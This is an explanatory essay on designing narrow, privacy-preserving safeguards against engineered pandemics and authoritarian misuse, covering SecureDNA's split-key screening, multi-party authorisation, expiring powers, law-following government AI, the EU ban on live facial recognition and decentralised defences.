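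Suppose the number 5 represents a piece of DNA. The supplier picks the random number 3, cubes the 5 and sends the result, 125. The keyserver's secret key is 2, so it squares 125 and returns 15,625. The supplier takes the cube root and gets 25, which is 5 squared, without having sent the 5 or received the key. With ordinary numbers, each could easily work out the other's secret, so real systems use arithmetic that is practically impossible to reverse.

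The system also splits the key among several keyservers. In one arrangement there are five, and any three can do the scrambling together, but two learn nothing about the key. If a president demanded the sequences from every harmless order, the database's operators could not hand them over, because they never had them. The suppliers would still have the sequences and the customers' names, so their records need separate protection.

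Baum and colleagues designed their system so that nobody would know the whole list of hazards. A public list could show attackers which newly discovered viruses were worth making. But with a secret list, a judge or journalist couldn't check whether someone had added a sequence for political reasons. Monrad and colleagues similarly want companies' screening to be uncertain enough that an attacker can't easily tell which companies might let an order through. That uncertainty also makes it harder for the public to find out whether the screening works. Independent reviewers with security clearance could hear appeals from customers, though the public would then have to trust the reviewers.

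Even when the key is split, one organization keeps some power over the system. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) note that a single foundation generates the key, issues the certificates the system relies on and releases its software. Everyone therefore still has to trust that foundation. The researchers also found a weakness in how the system's computers identified one another, which a later version fixed.

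General data-protection law in the European Union already bars companies from collecting more personal data than they need. In the United States, S. 3741 would require suppliers to support privacy-preserving ways of detecting split orders, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

### Several keys for the use of force

A government could split control of force in a similar way. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests requiring several parties to authorise their use, limiting how much force any one person can command, and restricting where the weapons can operate. Search warrants are an older way of splitting control, because a police officer and a judge must both agree to the search. If a screening system flagged an order, the police would still need a warrant to search the customer's laboratory.

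Suppose five officials hold keys and any three can authorise force. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of approving an illegal order, the chance that at least three will approve it is about 0.9 per cent. But if a president chose all five for their loyalty, the chance might be close to 100 per cent. The protection therefore depends on different institutions, such as the courts and the legislature, choosing the keyholders. Requiring all five keys would make abuse even harder, but one absent or bribed official could then block the country's defence.

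American law does not require several people to approve the use of military AI. Autonomous weapons are covered only by a Pentagon directive, which can be revoked, and Forethought says there are no specific rules for general-purpose AI systems in the military.

### Powers that expire

People who want to end a government power usually need a majority to repeal it, but if the power has an expiry date, they only need to stop a majority from renewing it. Expiry dates are therefore a natural remedy for the ratchet effect, in which governments keep some of the powers they gain in a crisis.

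Renewing surveillance powers can become routine. The US Congress renewed the surveillance law at issue in *Clapper* in 2012, 2018 and 2024. But in March 2020 it let another provision lapse, which the National Security Agency had once used to collect phone records in bulk. An expiry date can work if enough legislators are willing to refuse renewal. It does less to remove equipment, since cameras remain on the walls after the legal power to use them ends.

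Letting a DNA screening law lapse completely would be dangerous because an attacker could wait for it to expire. A better law might keep only its least intrusive part in force if legislators did not renew it, so suppliers would still check sequences but would delete their customers' records and stop sharing them. The American policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is weaker than an expiry date because the policy continues if nobody acts on the review.

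The sponsors of the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (S. 3741) describe screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops something more comprehensive. The more comprehensive system could bring better protection, wider monitoring or both. Companies may also come to depend on the rules, because an industry that earned its money from mandatory screening would have a strong reason to lobby for renewal. Senator Cotton's office lists several DNA companies among the bill's supporters, and Mehta and Hopkins recommend tax incentives to help the American screening industry grow.

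### Logs and machines that follow the law

SecureDNA gives suppliers signed and dated proof that they checked an order against a particular version of the hazard list. Governments could keep similar records of what their own AI systems do. Forethought proposes logging all government use of AI and having software report suspicious behaviour to congressional committees or to courts like the one that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance. It says the United States lacks this kind of oversight and is not on track to get it.

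Courts could trust such logs more if cryptography proved that nobody had altered them. Barez, Friend and colleagues list such proof as an unsolved problem for AI systems in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* and describe existing methods as brittle. Even an unalterable log would not show whether an official had entered the real reason for a search.

AI could also refuse illegal orders itself. Under proposals for law-following AI, developers would train government systems to obey the law as well as follow instructions. If a police chief told such a system to search DNA-testing customers' records for political opponents, it would refuse unless the law allowed the search. Forethought says researchers still have to work out which laws the systems should follow and how to judge whether an action is likely to be illegal. A leader might get round the restriction by changing the law or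 replacing the AI.

Developers could train government AI to refuse to break the law without giving it a duty to catch everyone who does. AI police that stopped every illegal act would eliminate the law-breaking that Marlinspike thinks societies learn from. Forethought also describes a narrower requirement, that government AI must not help anyone undermine the constitutional order. An American executive order requires government AI to be truthful and ideologically neutral, but a system with both qualities could still follow an illegal command.

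### Europe's limits on live facial recognition

Some kinds of monitoring may be too easy to misuse even with safeguards, and a legislature can ban them. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three main exceptions. Police may use it to find missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. A member state must pass its own law before its police can rely on these exceptions.

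A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can start immediately, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours and delete the data if they don't get it. This is much stricter than review after the fact. Barez and colleagues note that when police used live facial recognition at protests in Britain and Australia, courts reviewed it only months later.

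The ban has significant gaps. It does not cover searches of recorded footage, which come under looser rules. The AI Act also exempts national security, and Barez and colleagues say this exemption leaves room for dispute. A government that regards protesters as terrorists might try to use the exception for terrorism. If a later government repealed the ban, it might need only new software to turn its existing cameras into a facial-recognition network.

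### Defences that need no central watcher

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants technology that makes attacks fail without putting anyone in charge of watching for attackers. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he calls this approach "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration. His examples include cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and more secure software. He argues that when defence is easier than attack, people can protect themselves without giving a central authority much power over them.

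Suppose each person infected with a new virus passes it to three others on average. An epidemic shrinks when that average falls below one, so air filters and germ-killing lamps would have to prevent just over two-thirds of infections. Nobody would have to identify the attacker or read anyone's messages. Some building owners could even refuse to install the equipment, as long as enough others installed it. These defences can therefore tolerate individual refusal much better than DNA screening can.

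The main objection is that defence may not cover every threat. If each infected person would infect ten others, the same measures would have to prevent more than 90 per cent of infections, and far fewer people could refuse. In general, the share prevented must exceed 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each infected person would otherwise infect. Filters also do nothing against Bostrom's imaginary bomb made from glass and a battery, and he doubts that defence is enough wherever attack remains easier than defence.

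Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralised defence, accepts that it might not be ready in time for advanced AI. In a January 2025 essay, he suggested building large AI computers so that they stop unless three international bodies all sign a permit every week. One permit would apply to every machine, so the three bodies could not shut down a rival's computers while leaving their own running. This scheme needs a central mechanism, so Buterin does see a case for some central control.

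Screening and defence can also support each other. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), considers screening necessary but only one of many tools. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics. Better defences would reduce the harm from any attack that screening missed, which would weaken the case for monitoring everyone.

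### Who guards the sources of change?

These safeguards could all fail if a government could abolish them. One answer is a design from *AGI and Lock-in* that lets only endorsed sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection, alter an institution. For example, a society might permanently ban engineered pandemics and let voters change everything else. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to prevent anyone from locking in bad values later, but that creating that stability might require some of the same procedures as locking in particular values.

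Somebody would have to protect the sources of change. If only voters can change the list of banned DNA, someone can still control the list by controlling who may vote, how officials count the ballots or what voters hear. AI guards could protect the ballot boxes, but someone has to tell them what a fair election is. Moral reflection is even harder to protect, because people disagree about what counts as reflecting well. An official who certifies that citizens have reflected properly might certify only those who agree with the government.

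It is also unclear whether voters should be able to abolish elections. If they can, one bad election could end the arrangement's main source of change, but if they can't, the constitution contains a rule that nobody may change. Germany's constitution has such a rule, which forbids amendments that would abolish democracy. Since 1968 it has also given Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available.

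Germans' right to resist is useful only if they are physically able to resist. An AI police force that could stop all unauthorised resistance would leave them with the right but no way to use it. Probably the best available way to guard the sources of change is to divide the job among several groups that can block one another, including some people who can still refuse. For example, courts, election officials and the operators of government AI could each have the power to stop a change to the voting rules, but none could make one alone. They could still all collude, but a would-be ruler would have to win over more people.

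MacAskill prefers to put off deciding what to make permanent. He calls a society a "viatopia" if it is on track to reach a nearly best possible outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He proposes short, renewable pauses and temporary constitutions to help a society get there. He hopes that leaders who reflect a little will see that they need to reflect more. A law that required DNA screening for a few years, and made legislators examine the evidence before renewing it, would apply the same method on a small scale.

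This method relies on small steps leading to larger ones. OscarD, a commenter on MacAskill's essay who generally agrees with him, warns that people who favour rapid progress may fear that a short pause will lead to an indefinite one. Another commenter, Jacob Watts, points out that people's motives would change along the way, so it is not clear why a little reflection should lead to more. Viatopia therefore also depends on people being able to refuse the next step.

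### Would a narrow system stay narrow?

The strongest reason not to build even a limited system is that a government could expand it quickly, as Moscow did when it used a metro payment system to find protesters. Supporters can reply that having none is also dangerous, because people might demand total surveillance after a disaster that a limited system would have prevented. Both arguments concern the risk of ending up with total surveillance, so they can be compared.

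Suppose the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic this century is 10 per cent without DNA screening and 4 per cent with it, and that half of such disasters would lead governments to watch everyone. The chance of total surveillance by this route is then 5 per cent without screening and 2 per cent with it. Screening therefore reduces the overall danger of total surveillance if there is less than about a 3 per cent chance that governments would expand it into such a system without a disaster. It would also save the people the pandemics would have killed. These numbers are invented, but they show that the answer depends on how easily a government could expand the particular system.

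DNA screening software compares sequences, so it cannot be used to watch a crowd or listen to a union meeting. To turn it into general surveillance, a government would have to install new equipment, obtain new data and persuade many more people to cooperate, which would give opponents time to object. The customer records are easier to misuse, so they need the strictest limits. A government that had built a network of cameras and microphones for emergencies and left it switched off would already have nearly everything it needed for general surveillance. The case for having a limited system ready before a disaster is therefore good for DNA screening but much weaker for a Panopticon on standby.

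This approach works only when a threat depends on a few things that can be monitored. The synthetic DNA needed to make a pathogen, for example, comes from a fairly small number of suppliers and machines. If someone discovered how to destroy a city with materials found in every home, there would be no equivalent to monitor, and there might be no adequate defence. Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures such as tracking laboratory materials, but he warns that they cover only some threats and may work only for a time. If a weapon could evade all of these measures, people would have to choose between living with the danger and accepting much wider surveillance.
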